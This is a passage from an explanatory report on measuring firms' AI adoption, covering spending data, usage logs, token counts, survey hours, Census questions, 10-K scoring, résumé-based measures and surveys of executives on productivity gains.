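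Spending data can also miss AI that firms build in-house. JPMorganChase's data exclude custom developments, and Ramp's list of AI spending doesn't include the wages of a firm's own engineers. A bank whose staff build and run a fraud model on the bank's own computers could therefore appear to spend less on AI than a marketing agency with 30 chatbot subscriptions. These gaps probably affect large, established firms most, because they already pay for big software packages and can afford their own engineers. The gaps may account for some of the difference between the $3 per employee that large firms spend and the $23 that small firms spend.

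### When AI is an ingredient

Another problem with the top 1% figure is that it includes tokens firms use in the products they sell. A startup with 20 employees that sells an automated customer-service agent to airlines might buy $200,000 of tokens a month to answer passengers' questions, or $10,000 per employee. That would put it in the middle of Ramp's top 1%, even if none of its staff ever used AI in their own work. Its token bill would grow with sales and be a poor measure of how the firm has changed the way it works.

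Such firms could make up a good part of the group. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and says that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. But an engineering team may buy tokens both to write code and to run the company's product, and the department data don't separate the two uses.

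Ramp tends to treat high spending as a sign of advanced use. It called the top 1% "AI-pilled", compared their AI spending with engineers' salaries, and counts APIs among the most advanced products a firm can buy. Its index separates subscriptions and coding agents from tokens and APIs, which allows a partial check. If the gap between the top 1% and the median shrank greatly without tokens, APIs and rented processors, AI used in the products firms sell might explain much of it. But this would exclude too much, because some firms use APIs for internal work such as matching invoices. It would be more precise to ask the few hundred firms in the top 1% what share of their tokens serves their own customers.

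The problem matters less at lower levels of spending. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) classifies a firm as a high-intensity adopter if its monthly spending per employee is in the top third, which at first takes only about $30. A firm can easily reach that level with ordinary subscriptions. Even so, Ramp concedes that a spending threshold is "not necessarily the ideal way to describe great AI adoption".

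## Measuring how heavily staff use AI

A firm with 100 chatbot subscriptions gets the same bill whether its staff use them every hour or never log in. The provider can tell the difference because its servers record when each message was sent and from which account. These records don't depend on memory, as survey answers do. A worker answering a survey can only estimate how long they used AI last week, and a manager answering for 3,000 people can hardly estimate it at all.

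The records also cover every user of the product, so the results don't depend on who replies to a survey. They include the messages, which software can sort by type of work without a person reading them.

### The ChatGPT Enterprise study

Chatterji and colleagues follow organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. For each week, they count messages, active users and output tokens (those the model generates). A week in which a firm has the product but nobody opens it counts as zero, so idle subscriptions correctly lower the averages.

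Three smaller samples add detail. The first links use to job titles six months after adoption, and contains 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations. The second contains 8.7 million messages from 973 of those organizations, which software sorted by task. The third links ChatGPT accounts to revenue, assets and employee numbers from Compustat, a database of public companies' financial data. It includes 417 American companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise and, for comparison, 11,784 that don't.

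Three of the five authors are OpenAI employees, and OpenAI paid the other two as contractors. The 417 companies are a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers, which the authors drew to avoid revealing too much about its business. Outsiders can't easily check the results, though none of this makes them wrong.

The sevenfold growth in output tokens sped up in early 2026 for both old and new customers. A change that reached everyone at once, such as a better model, seems a more likely cause than firms learning to use AI. If learning were the cause, firms that started at different dates should have sped up at different times. Part of the growth may also come from longer answers, since the figure counts tokens, not requests.

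Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly ChatGPT users at the average firm, and early-career workers made up 7%. But the average early-career user sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. These figures don't show what share of early-career workers or executives use ChatGPT, because the study counted the users in each group but not the employees.

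More than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing in a given week. Legal questions and market research were also common among users, but accounted for relatively few messages. A firm could conclude that legal work is a common use of AI or a minor one, depending on whether it counted users or messages.

### Four measures of intensity

Chatterji and colleagues use four measures of how intensely a firm uses ChatGPT. The last column of the table gives their results for public companies, adjusted for industry and finances.

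| Weekly measure | What it captures | What it can hide | In larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per employee | Total use relative to the workforce | Whether many people or a few send the messages | Lower |
| Active users per employee | How widely staff use AI | Whether they use it once a week or all day | Lower |
| Output tokens per employee | How much text the model produces | Whether one heavy user produces most of it | Lower |
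| Messages per active user | How heavily users rely on it | Everyone who never opens it | About the same |

Messages per employee equal active users per employee multiplied by messages per active user, so two firms can have the same number of messages per employee but differ widely on the other two measures, as firms A and B did. Token counts also reflect the size of each request. A "thanks" and a request for a 40-page report each count as one message, but the report request produces far more tokens.

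A firm with twice as many employees as another is estimated to use roughly 37% fewer output tokens per employee, and the share of its employees who use ChatGPT each week is two to four percentage points lower. Messages per active user hardly differ. Large companies therefore seem to use less AI per employee because a smaller share of their staff use the product at all.

Firms rank in the opposite order on adoption. Public companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in a given year.

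As with Ramp's spending figures, some of this reversal may come from dividing by the number of employees. If a retailer has 50,000 employees, and only the 5,000 who work at desks use ChatGPT every week, its share of active users is 10%. A design agency with 100 employees, all at desks, has a share of 50% if only half of them use it. Dividing by the number of employees who could plausibly use a chatbot would be fairer, but company accounts don't include that number.

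### Tokens as the new kilowatt-hour

Economists have long used electricity consumption as a rough guide to industrial activity, because a factory that runs its machines longer uses more power. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a similar hope for tokens. Providers already count tokens for billing, so the data could be available almost immediately and would cover many kinds of work.

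The economists Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu measured AI use with data on 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. They combined growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index, then looked at which companies' share prices rose with it. Their data cover about 2% of global use, and OpenRouter's customers are probably heavier and more cost-conscious users than most. The data also don't show how many tokens any particular company used, so they can't identify heavy adopters.

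A more basic weakness of the comparison with electricity is that two models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same task, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whichever power station supplies it. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) calls tokens "heterogeneous economic objects" for this sort of reason. The number of tokens per task also changes over time. Fortune (2026) reports that an analysis by the consultancy Bain found the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, so token use rose 5.5-fold and spending only 2.75-fold. The analysts attribute part of the growth to newer models that use more tokens per query, which would raise the count even if people made no more queries.

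Agents distort the count further. A chatbot usually answers once and stops. An agent plans, uses software tools, checks the result and tries again, and every round of this loop uses more tokens (*Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026). In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who are also all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, measured the effect in OpenAI's records. In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, only 17.3% of users with business accounts used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens. The average Codex user therefore generated about ten times as many tokens through Codex as the average business user did through ChatGPT.

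Because a few workers account for so much of AI use, totals are a poor guide to how much a typical worker uses it. A firm could double its token count by hiring a few programmers who use AI heavily. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but its share of each engineer's tokens averaged 26.8% because most had used it little or not at all.

The value of a token also varies. Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. On average, token use rises with the value of the work, if wages are a guide to value. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants,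 and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

The value of a token may also be falling. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but it's unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. In an interview for TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), Stanford professor Christopher Potts uses the word "tokenflation" for the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces.

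Like a token, a kilowatt-hour has no fixed value, since it can run a steel mill or light an empty office. Electricity use was still a useful measure because factories kept the same machines for years, so a change in power use usually meant a change in activity. With AI, a new model can change the number of tokens per task overnight. Token counts are probably most informative within one firm over a few months, if the firm keeps the same models and counts its agents' tokens separately.

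### Hours of work

Surveys can measure AI use in hours, which are comparable across AI products. The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly American survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many workdays they used it and how long they used it on those days. According to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, the possible answers for days are one, more than one, or every workday, and those for time per day are less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

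These brackets are wide. Someone who used AI every workday for "one to four hours" could have spent anywhere from five to twenty hours on it in a five-day week. If their use grew from 70 minutes a day to 200, their answer wouldn't change.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results. Dividing the second and third rows by the first shows how much of the change came from more people using AI and how much from each person using it more. This assumes that AI users work the same hours as everyone else.

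| | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which workers used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours of use per user, in a 40-hour week | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Hours saved per user, in a 40-hour week | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Workers' total time using AI grew by about half, and roughly three-quarters of that growth came from new users. Time spent per user rose by only about 10% in nearly two years, and time saved per user didn't rise at all. Yet among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers, output tokens nearly quadrupled in nine months. The two sources cover different people, and the wide time brackets may hide some growth, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase in tokens came from more text per hour of use rather than more time spent using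 AI.

The figures for time saved are less reliable than those for time spent because users have to imagine a week without AI. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the survey asks them how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it.

Survey hours also miss work that an agent does alone, because the question covers only time spent actively using AI. Johnston and colleagues found that the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI ran several agents at once, for a combined total of about 71 hours or more in an average day. They argue that counts of active users and messages will become less informative as agents spread. They propose tracking how long agents run, how many a person runs at the same time, how often staff reuse a set of instructions, and how long the delegated tasks would take a human.

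Most workers use AI far less than this. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30% hadn't used it at all. Bick, Blandin and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share passes 70% in only one out of six. People with very similar jobs often differ in whether they use it.

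### Microsoft's and Anthropic's records

Microsoft is well placed to study AI use in office work because its Copilot assistant is part of programs such as Word and Outlook. *AI in the Enterprise*, by Counts, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), analysed about 5.5 million sessions with Copilot's chat feature. It estimates that 82–89% of this use was for work, compared with 27% in an earlier study of ChatGPT. Nearly 60% of requests were for information or for improvements to existing text. The study leaves out what people do with Copilot inside a document or inbox, so an employee who has Outlook summarize every email thread might not appear in it.

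For intensity, Microsoft mostly publishes growth rates. *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports more than 30 million paid Copilot subscriptions and says that conversations per user nearly doubled in a year. It doesn't give the starting level, so the rise could be from one conversation a week to two or from 50 to 100. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) adds that the number of active agents grew 15-fold in a year. An agent is "active" if someone used it on at least one day in a 28-day period or it completed one run by itself. An agent that somebody tried once counts the same as one that processes every invoice, so this is closer to a yes-or-no measure than a measure of intensity.

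Message counts can be misleading when staff use different AI products. In Anthropic's records, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its ordinary chat product or its Cowork agent had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human request. A firm that moved its writers from chat or Cowork to Claude Code could see messages per user fall by more than 90% with no fall in the number of posts.

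Both companies' studies describe conversations rather than firms, so they can't rank firms by use per employee as the ChatGPT Enterprise study can. Their findings about tasks are also hard to compare. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on which tasks people use AI for, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

They think the main cause is that software classifies conversations from their text, usually without information about the user's job. A lawyer revising a contract and a nurse revising a leaflet both appear to be editing. More than 15% of the chats in OpenAI's data fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that official job descriptions list for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Job titles like those Chatterji and colleagues have would help, though they are missing for some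 users.

### One product at a time

Each provider has usage data only for its own product. A bank might give Copilot to its office staff, Claude to its programmers and ChatGPT Enterprise to its marketing department. OpenAI would then see a huge firm with hardly any users, even if nearly everyone there uses AI daily. If large companies are more likely to buy from several providers, this could explain part of their low use per employee in the ChatGPT data. The comparison group has the same problem, since many of the 11,784 companies without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may use a competitor's product.

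The ChatGPT Enterprise study also excludes personal accounts and use through OpenAI's API, so a firm that replaced a team's daily chats with an automated system could appear to use less AI. Combining several providers' records would solve much of this, but the providers compete and guard their customers' data. A firm could more easily add up its own logs, and a statistical agency could then ask a sample of firms for their totals.

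Even complete records of use would not measure output. A draft that a lawyer deletes uses as many tokens as one that she files in court, and staff whose managers reward heavy use may inflate their use on purpose. Skill can also reduce measured use, because a worker who explains the task properly can get a usable answer with one message instead of five.

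## Measuring integration into functions and processes

Suppose two insurers each spend $50,000 a month on AI. At the first, claims handlers use a chatbot to draft letters. Each letter takes five minutes instead of ten, but a claim still waits a week for a manager's approval. At the second, a model reads every claim on arrival, pays the simple ones and sends the rest to the right specialist, so customers with simple claims get their money the same day. Both firms could also use the same number of tokens, but only the second has changed how it handles claims.

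Integration is worth measuring because some work requires a firm to put AI into the process itself. Yu and colleagues argue that a chatbot may make individual workers faster but may not be enough by itself to find new drug molecules or manage a retailer's supply chain.

Deep integration can be harmful. If the second insurer's model pays fraudulent claims, it will keep paying them until someone notices, whereas a claims handler can ignore a bad draft. A measure of integration therefore shows how much AI could change a firm's results, for better or worse. Integration is also harder to measure than spending or use, because bills and server logs don't record how a firm organizes its work.

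### Functions and tasks in the Census supplement

The simplest approach is to ask firms. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau included extra questions on AI in its regular business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the roughly 117,000 responses to describe three layers of adoption: whether a firm uses AI, which business functions it uses AI in, and which tasks its workers use generative AI for.

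Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions where AI use is least common. For a manufacturer or retailer, this would mean that most AI use is in office work rather than in making or delivering the product.

Since 57% of adopters use AI in three functions or fewer, only about 8% of all American firms use it in four or more. Workers' use is similarly narrow. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report that they use it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. About 65% of these firms limit it to three types of task or fewer.

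The layers overlap only partly. Workers use AI in 23% of firms, and 18% of firms use it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms must have workers who use AI but report no use in any function. The true share is higher, because some firms use AI in a function but have no workers using it for tasks. Weighted by employment, the rates are 41% and 32%, so firms with worker use but no function use account for at least 9% of employment.

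These firms' answers may be less contradictory than they look, because an owner may know that an assistant drafts emails with a chatbot but not count this as the company using AI in a function. TechInformed points out that the person answering for the firm also answers the questions about workers, so the survey can't detect use that staff hide from their managers.

The supplement also measures how AI affects tasks. Of the firms that use AI, 91% use it to assist people with tasks, and 66% use it only for that. About a quarter of these firms therefore also use it to replace tasks or create new ones. Among firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number.

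### Functional scope, performance and job cuts

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* then uses regressions to test whether deeper use of AI goes with better business results. It measures depth by the number of functions in which a firm uses AI, the use of AI in workers' tasks, and operational investment. Operational investment presumably reflects the supplement's questions on operational changes, which Grundy and Breaux describe as covering training, workflow adjustments and new technology. All three measures of depth correlate positively with a firm's commercial performance.

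For employment, however, the three measures give different results. Firms with AI in more functions are more likely to report a fall in employment, and so are firms that invest more in operational changes. The use of AI in workers' tasks has no significant link with falling employment once the regressions account for the other two measures.

This is probably the best evidence in the survey that integration matters separately from the amount of use. If only the amount mattered, the tasks measure should have predicted job cuts too.

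It's still a correlation, and cause and effect could run the other way. A firm may put AI into several departments because it has already decided to cut costs, and a firm that is doing well can afford more training and more experiments. The survey also has respondents describe performance and employment by choosing from a list of qualitative answers. An optimistic manager might rate the business highly and also overstate how many functions use AI.

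Job cuts are also rare, with only 2% of firms reporting that AI has reduced their employment. If, hypothetically, 1% of firms with AI in few functions had cut jobs, compared with 4% of those with AI in many, the risk would be four times as high in the second group, but 96% of those firms would have cut no jobs.

Functional scope is also an imperfect measure of integration. If each department at the first insurer used the same chatbot for letters, the firm could report AI in a dozen functions without having changed a single process, while the second insurer might report AI in just one. Scope also depends on firm size, because a company with six employees may have no separate research or human resources function in which to use AI. The questions on workflow changes come closer to measuring integration, but a firm could answer yes whether it had added a checklist or rebuilt its claims department.

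### Scoring annual reports

Yu and colleagues use 10-Ks rather than questionnaires. These are detailed reports that large American public companies must file every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them, so they should contain less hype than a press release.

The study covers 510 companies in the S&P 500 share index from 2016 to 2025. A keyword search picks out the paragraphs that mention AI or related terms. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then reads those paragraphs and scores the company from 1 to 5 for that year. The table summarizes the scoring rules, with examples from the paper.

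| Score | What the filing has to show | Example | Share of firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence that the firm uses AI | Everest, an insurer, mentions the cost of complying with AI rules | 18% |
| 2 | The firm is exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains staff to help customers with AI | 15% |
| 3 | AI is in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial effects | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI in customer service and fraud prevention | 45% |
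| 4 | AI is in production, and the firm expects financial results from it | FedEx says AI is creating opportunities to improve efficiency | 10% |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and financial performance, and embedded across the business | Meta uses AI to rank content, target advertisements and develop products | 11% |

The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Technology companies account for two-thirds of this group. Half of all technology companies scored 5, compared with 4% of financial companies and 6% of the rest. The share of these large companies that count as having adopted AI is therefore 82% if the minimum score is 2, 67% if it is 3, 21% if it is 4 and 11% if it is 5.

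Yu and colleagues checked the scores by comparing industry averages with other data, and found a correlation of 0.76 with Census adoption rates and 0.87 with Ramp's 2025 rates. The scores therefore put industries in a sensible order, though this is a fairly easy test, since almost any measure would place software above utilities. These correlations don't show that the scores can rank firms within an industry. Among banks, 85% scored 3 in 2025, so the method barely distinguishes one bank from another.

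The bigger problem is that companies leave out some of the AI they use. A 10-K must be truthful, but it doesn't have to describe every system the company runs. Netflix scored 1 in all ten years, although its film recommendations are one of the best-known uses of machine learning. Amazon scored 1 from 2016 to 2018, when it was already selling speakers with its Alexa voice assistant. Visa's score went from 4 in 2020 to 1 in 2021 and 2022, then to 5 in 2024. Visa is unlikely to have given up AI for two years, so the wording of its filings probably changed more than its use of AI did.

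### Profit margins and revenue per employee

Yu and colleagues then use regressions to relate the scores to financial results, comparing each company with itself over time and with other companies in the same year. The table shows the estimated difference from a company with a score of 1, calculated from their coefficients.

| Score | Profit margin, non-technology firms | Profit margin, technology firms | Revenue per employee, non-technology firms | Revenue per employee, technology firms |
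|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.7 points | +2.8 points | −4% | −7% |
| 3 | −2.7 points | +2.7 points | −4% | −9% |
| 4 | +2.4 points | +4.3 points | −1% | −7% |
| 5 | +12.6 points | +5.0 points | 0% | −7% |

Outside the technology sector, margins dip at the lower scores and rise at the top, a pattern that Yu and colleagues call a J-curve. The dip at a score of 2 is not statistically significant, and neither is the dip at 3 when the regression allows for different trends in each sector. The rise at 5 remains significant in that regression, but only 19 non-technology firms have reached that score. When the researchers plot average margins, they say that a comparison at that level is not meaningful. The estimate of 12.6 points comes from the same 19 firms.

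They find no productivity gain from AI at any score, measured by revenue per employee, and describe this as no significant association. That description is accurate for scores of 4 and 5 outside the technology sector, but non-technology firms at scores of 2 and 3 had about 4% lower revenue per employee than those at a score of 1, a statistically significant difference.

The scoring rules give another reason to doubt the link with profit, because they partly build it in. A company has to write about expected cost savings or revenue to score 4, and has to present AI as central to its financial performance to score 5. Fiserv reported that it was already using AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention across a number of its products, but this counts as a 3, which the study labels the "pilot phase".

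Managers are probably more willing to credit AI with financial benefits when they have good results to explain. Suppose 100 companies have identical AI systems that have no effect on profit. Half have profit margins of 15% and half 9%. If 60% of the more profitable companies write about AI's financial benefits, but only 20% of the others do, then 40 companies score 4 or 5, with an average margin of 13.5%. The other 60 score 3, with an average of 11%. AI would appear to add 2.5 percentage points to the higher scorers' margins, although it has no effect. Comparing each company with itself over time doesn't remove the problem, because a company may be more willing to credit AI in a good year than in a bad one.

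It is unclear how much of the result this explains. One way to check would be to remove every reference to financial results from the scoring rules and score the same paragraphs again. If companies with AI in many processes still had higher margins, the finding would be much more convincing.

### Job postings and résumés

A firm that builds AI into its processes usually needs people who know how to do it. Some economists therefore measure adoption by looking for AI skills in firms' job advertisements or in their employees' résumés. These records go back many years, so economists can use them to study adoption before statistical agencies asked about it.

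Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, take this further than most. They use résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and work in three steps:

1. They find the employees at each firm whose résumés show that they develop AI applications, whom they call "AI integrators".
2. A language model extracts what each application does.
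3. Software compares these descriptions with official lists of the tasks in each occupation, to find the tasks that the application could affect.

The result shows both how much AI a firm has and where it is likely to affect the firm's work. For example, it could distinguish a firm that automates expense reports from one that uses a customer service chatbot, even if both had hired the same number of AI specialists.

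Job postings alone are weaker evidence than résumés because, as Hampole and colleagues note, they show what a firm intends to do. The firm may never fill the post, whereas a résumé at least shows that someone took the job.

Both methods can miss AI that firms buy rather than build. If one insurer hires 20 data scientists to build a claims model and another buys a similar model from a software company, the first will look like a heavy adopter and the second may not appear to use AI. Hampole and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses outsourced development. They cite survey data showing that 49% of firms that use AI intensively do their own AI research and development, or 77% when weighted by employment. The rest therefore tend to be smaller, and a résumé-based measure is likely to overlook many of them.

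Such measures can even move in the wrong direction. If a bank replaces its own fraud model with a supplier's and lets its five machine-learning engineers go, measured adoption falls to zero even though every payment still passes through a model. This problem has probably grown since 2023, when Hampole and colleagues' data end, because firms can now subscribe to a capable general-purpose model.

In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that differences like these can lead researchers to different conclusions about AI's effects. Datasets vary in whether they record the invention of AI or its use, and in whether they capture work inside the firm or outsourcing. A study based on résumés mostly covers firms that build AI, so its results may not apply to firms that only buy it.

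### One application at a time

Each of these measures gives one answer for a whole firm, whereas Castellacci would record each AI application separately. In a French survey he cites, nearly 15% of firms that use AI both buy and develop it. The US Social Security Administration bought a model that picks out disability applications for a quick decision, and built its own model to do something similar for claims awaiting a hearing.

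An application, in his definition, is a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within one organization. He classifies it on four dimensions:

- **Novelty:** whether the use is new only to this organization or new to its whole market.
- **Sourcing:** whether the organization built the AI or bought it.
- **Objective:** whether the aim is to work more efficiently, to serve customers better, or to search for new knowledge, such as a drug compound.
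- **Technology:** whether the AI makes predictions from structured data, interprets images and other sensor data, or generates content.

The first two dimensions produce four types.

| | The use is already established in the market | The use is new to the market |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm buys the AI** | Adoption | Co-invention |
| **The firm builds the AI** | Internalisation | AI innovation |

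Adding three objectives and three technologies gives 36 possible types. "Adoption" here covers only bought technology in an established use, which is a narrower meaning than in most research.

Co-invention is the type that other measures are most likely to miss. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein coined the term in 1996 for the inventive work firms did to make business computers useful. Buyers had to do a lot of this work because it depended on knowledge of their own processes and data. It cost more for complex and unusual applications, which helps explain why computers spread quickly in some settings and slowly in others.

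One of Castellacci's examples is PepsiCo, which installed three-dimensional vision systems in its factories. Using cameras to check product quality is an old idea, but Castellacci judges that such high-precision use was not standard in the industry. The system reduced waste by 0.15% and saved more than $100,000 a year on each production line, according to a World Economic Forum report on successful AI projects.

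Most of the other measures would hardly register this system. If PepsiCo removed every camera, it would still answer yes to an adoption survey as long as someone in the company used AI for something else. The system works without any employee sending a message or using a token. Yu and colleagues give PepsiCo a 4 for 2025, but we can't tell from that score whether it reflects cameras, chatbots or sales forecasts. The savings would also be hard to see in the company's accounts. Even 1,000 production lines would save only about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of PepsiCo's revenue of more than $90 billion.

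### Difficulties with counting applications

Novelty is the hardest of the four dimensions to measure. Judging whether an application is new to its market requires knowing what the firm's competitors are doing, and the answer changes when they copy it. None of the three inventories of AI applications that Castellacci examines records novelty, so he can give examples of co-invention but can't say how common it is. None of the 44 firm-level studies he reviews records novelty either.

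The other dimensions are easier to measure, but still not straightforward. The largest inventory lists 3,611 applications in US federal agencies, of which only 1,140 had enough information to classify by sourcing, objective and technology. About 72% of those 1,140 were intended to improve efficiency and 6% to serve the public. Where agencies recorded the source, they had bought 37% of applications, built 36% themselves and used a mixture of contractors and their own staff for the remaining 27%. This mixed group doesn't fit easily into either row of the table.

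A simple count would also give a coding assistant for 5,000 programmers the same weight as a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Castellacci recognizes that the importance of a firm's applications matters more than their number, but he doesn't propose a way to weight them.

He also argues that adoption in his narrow sense has no economic effect of its own, because it only reproduces what is already standard. That claim seems too strong. Diesel locomotives were well established by the time the last American railroads bought them, but those railroads still gained from replacing steam. A firm that catches up with its competitors may gain no advantage over them, but it can still produce more with the same resources, and so can the economy as a whole.

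Surveys could also weight applications with a measure like Mansfield's, which was the share of a railroad's locomotives that were diesels. They could ask a firm to name its three most important AI applications and estimate what share of the relevant work involves each one. The second insurer would report that its application is used on 100% of claims. The first might report that a chatbot helps with half of its letters and that none of its claims decisions involve AI.

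## Do firms that use more AI gain more?

An insurer that pays simple claims in a day instead of a week should become more productive, either by winning customers or by handling more claims with the same staff. Experiments have found sizeable productivity gains in particular jobs, such as customer support. Economists disagree about whether whole firms have gained much so far, and whether the heaviest users of AI have gained the most.

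### A survey of finance chiefs

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 750 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 on what AI had cost their firms and what it had changed. Most were chief financial officers (CFOs) of American firms, and the median firm had 118 employees.

The median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, but a few giant firms raised the mean to $8.3 million. The paper's standard deviation implies that one firm planned to spend at least $2.8 billion, about half the sample's total. In 2025 the median was $2,000, because about four in ten firms spent nothing.

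In a revised version from May 2026, Baslandze and colleagues put median AI spending for 2026 at $357 per employee in firms with fewer than 500 staff and $258 in larger ones. That is about $30 and $21 a month, somewhat more than the $16 median among Ramp's paying customers. However, the CFOs' figures also include training and services.

The survey produced two measures of what AI did for productivity. Executives said directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also said how much it had changed revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculated an implied gain:

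implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its employment by 0.2%, the implied gain is 1.2%. The two measures give quite different averages.

| Average gain in labour productivity due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their revenue and employment answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

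The median executive reported no gain in 2025 on either measure, so a minority of firms produce these averages. The averages are also rough, because executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints, and "little to no change" counted as zero. A true gain of 0.5% would therefore probably be recorded as zero, and one of 1.5% would be recorded as 3%. But the gap between the two measures remained when the researchers used the top or bottom of each range instead.

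Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind improvements in the work itself. In all four sectors they studied, the gain that executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain they expect for 2026, which fits a lag of one year. This explanation is plausible, but the 2026 figure is a forecast. If the explanation is right, executives' answers about 2026, given after the year ends, should imply a gain of about 1.8%. If the implied gain is still 0.6%, a better explanation would be that executives were optimistic or that the time saved never benefited customers.

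The researchers checked that CFOs' forecasts of their own firms' sales and wages tend to come true, but nobody can check forecasts of AI's contribution in the same way because company accounts don't record that contribution.

### Capital, TFP and new products

Baslandze and colleagues then split the implied gain into two parts:

implied gain = capital share × growth in capital per worker + TFP growth

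Each term counts only the changes that executives attribute to AI. The capital share ranges from 0.2 in low-skill services to 0.4 in manufacturing and construction. Suppose AI raises a bank's revenue per employee by 2% and its capital per employee by 1%. With a capital share of 0.3, capital accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the gain and TFP for the other 1.7.

In that example, capital accounts for 15% of the total, roughly the survey average. During the computer boom of the 1990s, by contrast, capital and TFP contributed about equally to American productivity growth. Firms bought their computers, which counted as capital. But more than half of AI spending at large firms, and nearly two-thirds at small ones, now goes to subscriptions, services and training, which don't count as capital.

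TFP here includes price increases as well as real improvements, because the researchers measure revenue rather than value added (revenue minus the goods and services a firm buys in). A firm that spends an extra $1 million on AI subscriptions and sells an extra $1 million of services as a result would also show a TFP gain.

The firms' reasons for investing in AI help explain where the gains come from. The table shows how much larger the gain was, in percentage points, at firms that rated a motive as very or extremely important. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

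| Motive for investing in AI | Reported gain, 2025 | Implied gain, 2025 | Implied gain, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or improve products | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Reach or serve customers better | 0.0* | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Make production more efficient | +1.1 | −0.2* | +1.0 |
| Improve decisions and management | +1.1 | −0.4* | −0.3* |
| Reduce labour costs | +0.4* | +0.2* | +0.4* |

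Executives who wanted efficiency or better decisions from AI reported larger gains in 2025, but those gains don't appear in their answers about revenue and employment. Executives who wanted new products or more customers did see more revenue per employee. This difference may explain some of the gap between the gains executives reported and those implied by their revenue and employment answers.

The measure captures gains from products better than gains from cost cutting, though. A factory that uses AI to halve its energy bill shows no implied gain, because its revenue and headcount haven't changed. The motives and a firm's sector together explain only 6% of the variation in implied gains in 2025.

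Job cuts account for more of the expected gain at large firms. The May version gives expected gains for 2026 of 2.4% at firms with 500 or more employees and 1.6% at smaller ones. (It labels these medians, but they are almost certainly means, since the median for the full sample is zero.) Large firms expect AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, so nearly a third of their gain would come from having fewer staff.

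### Nine in ten executives see no effect

The four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues is much less encouraging. According to the NBER summary, 89% of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%. If all of that gain came from the other 11%, those firms gained about 2.6% on average.

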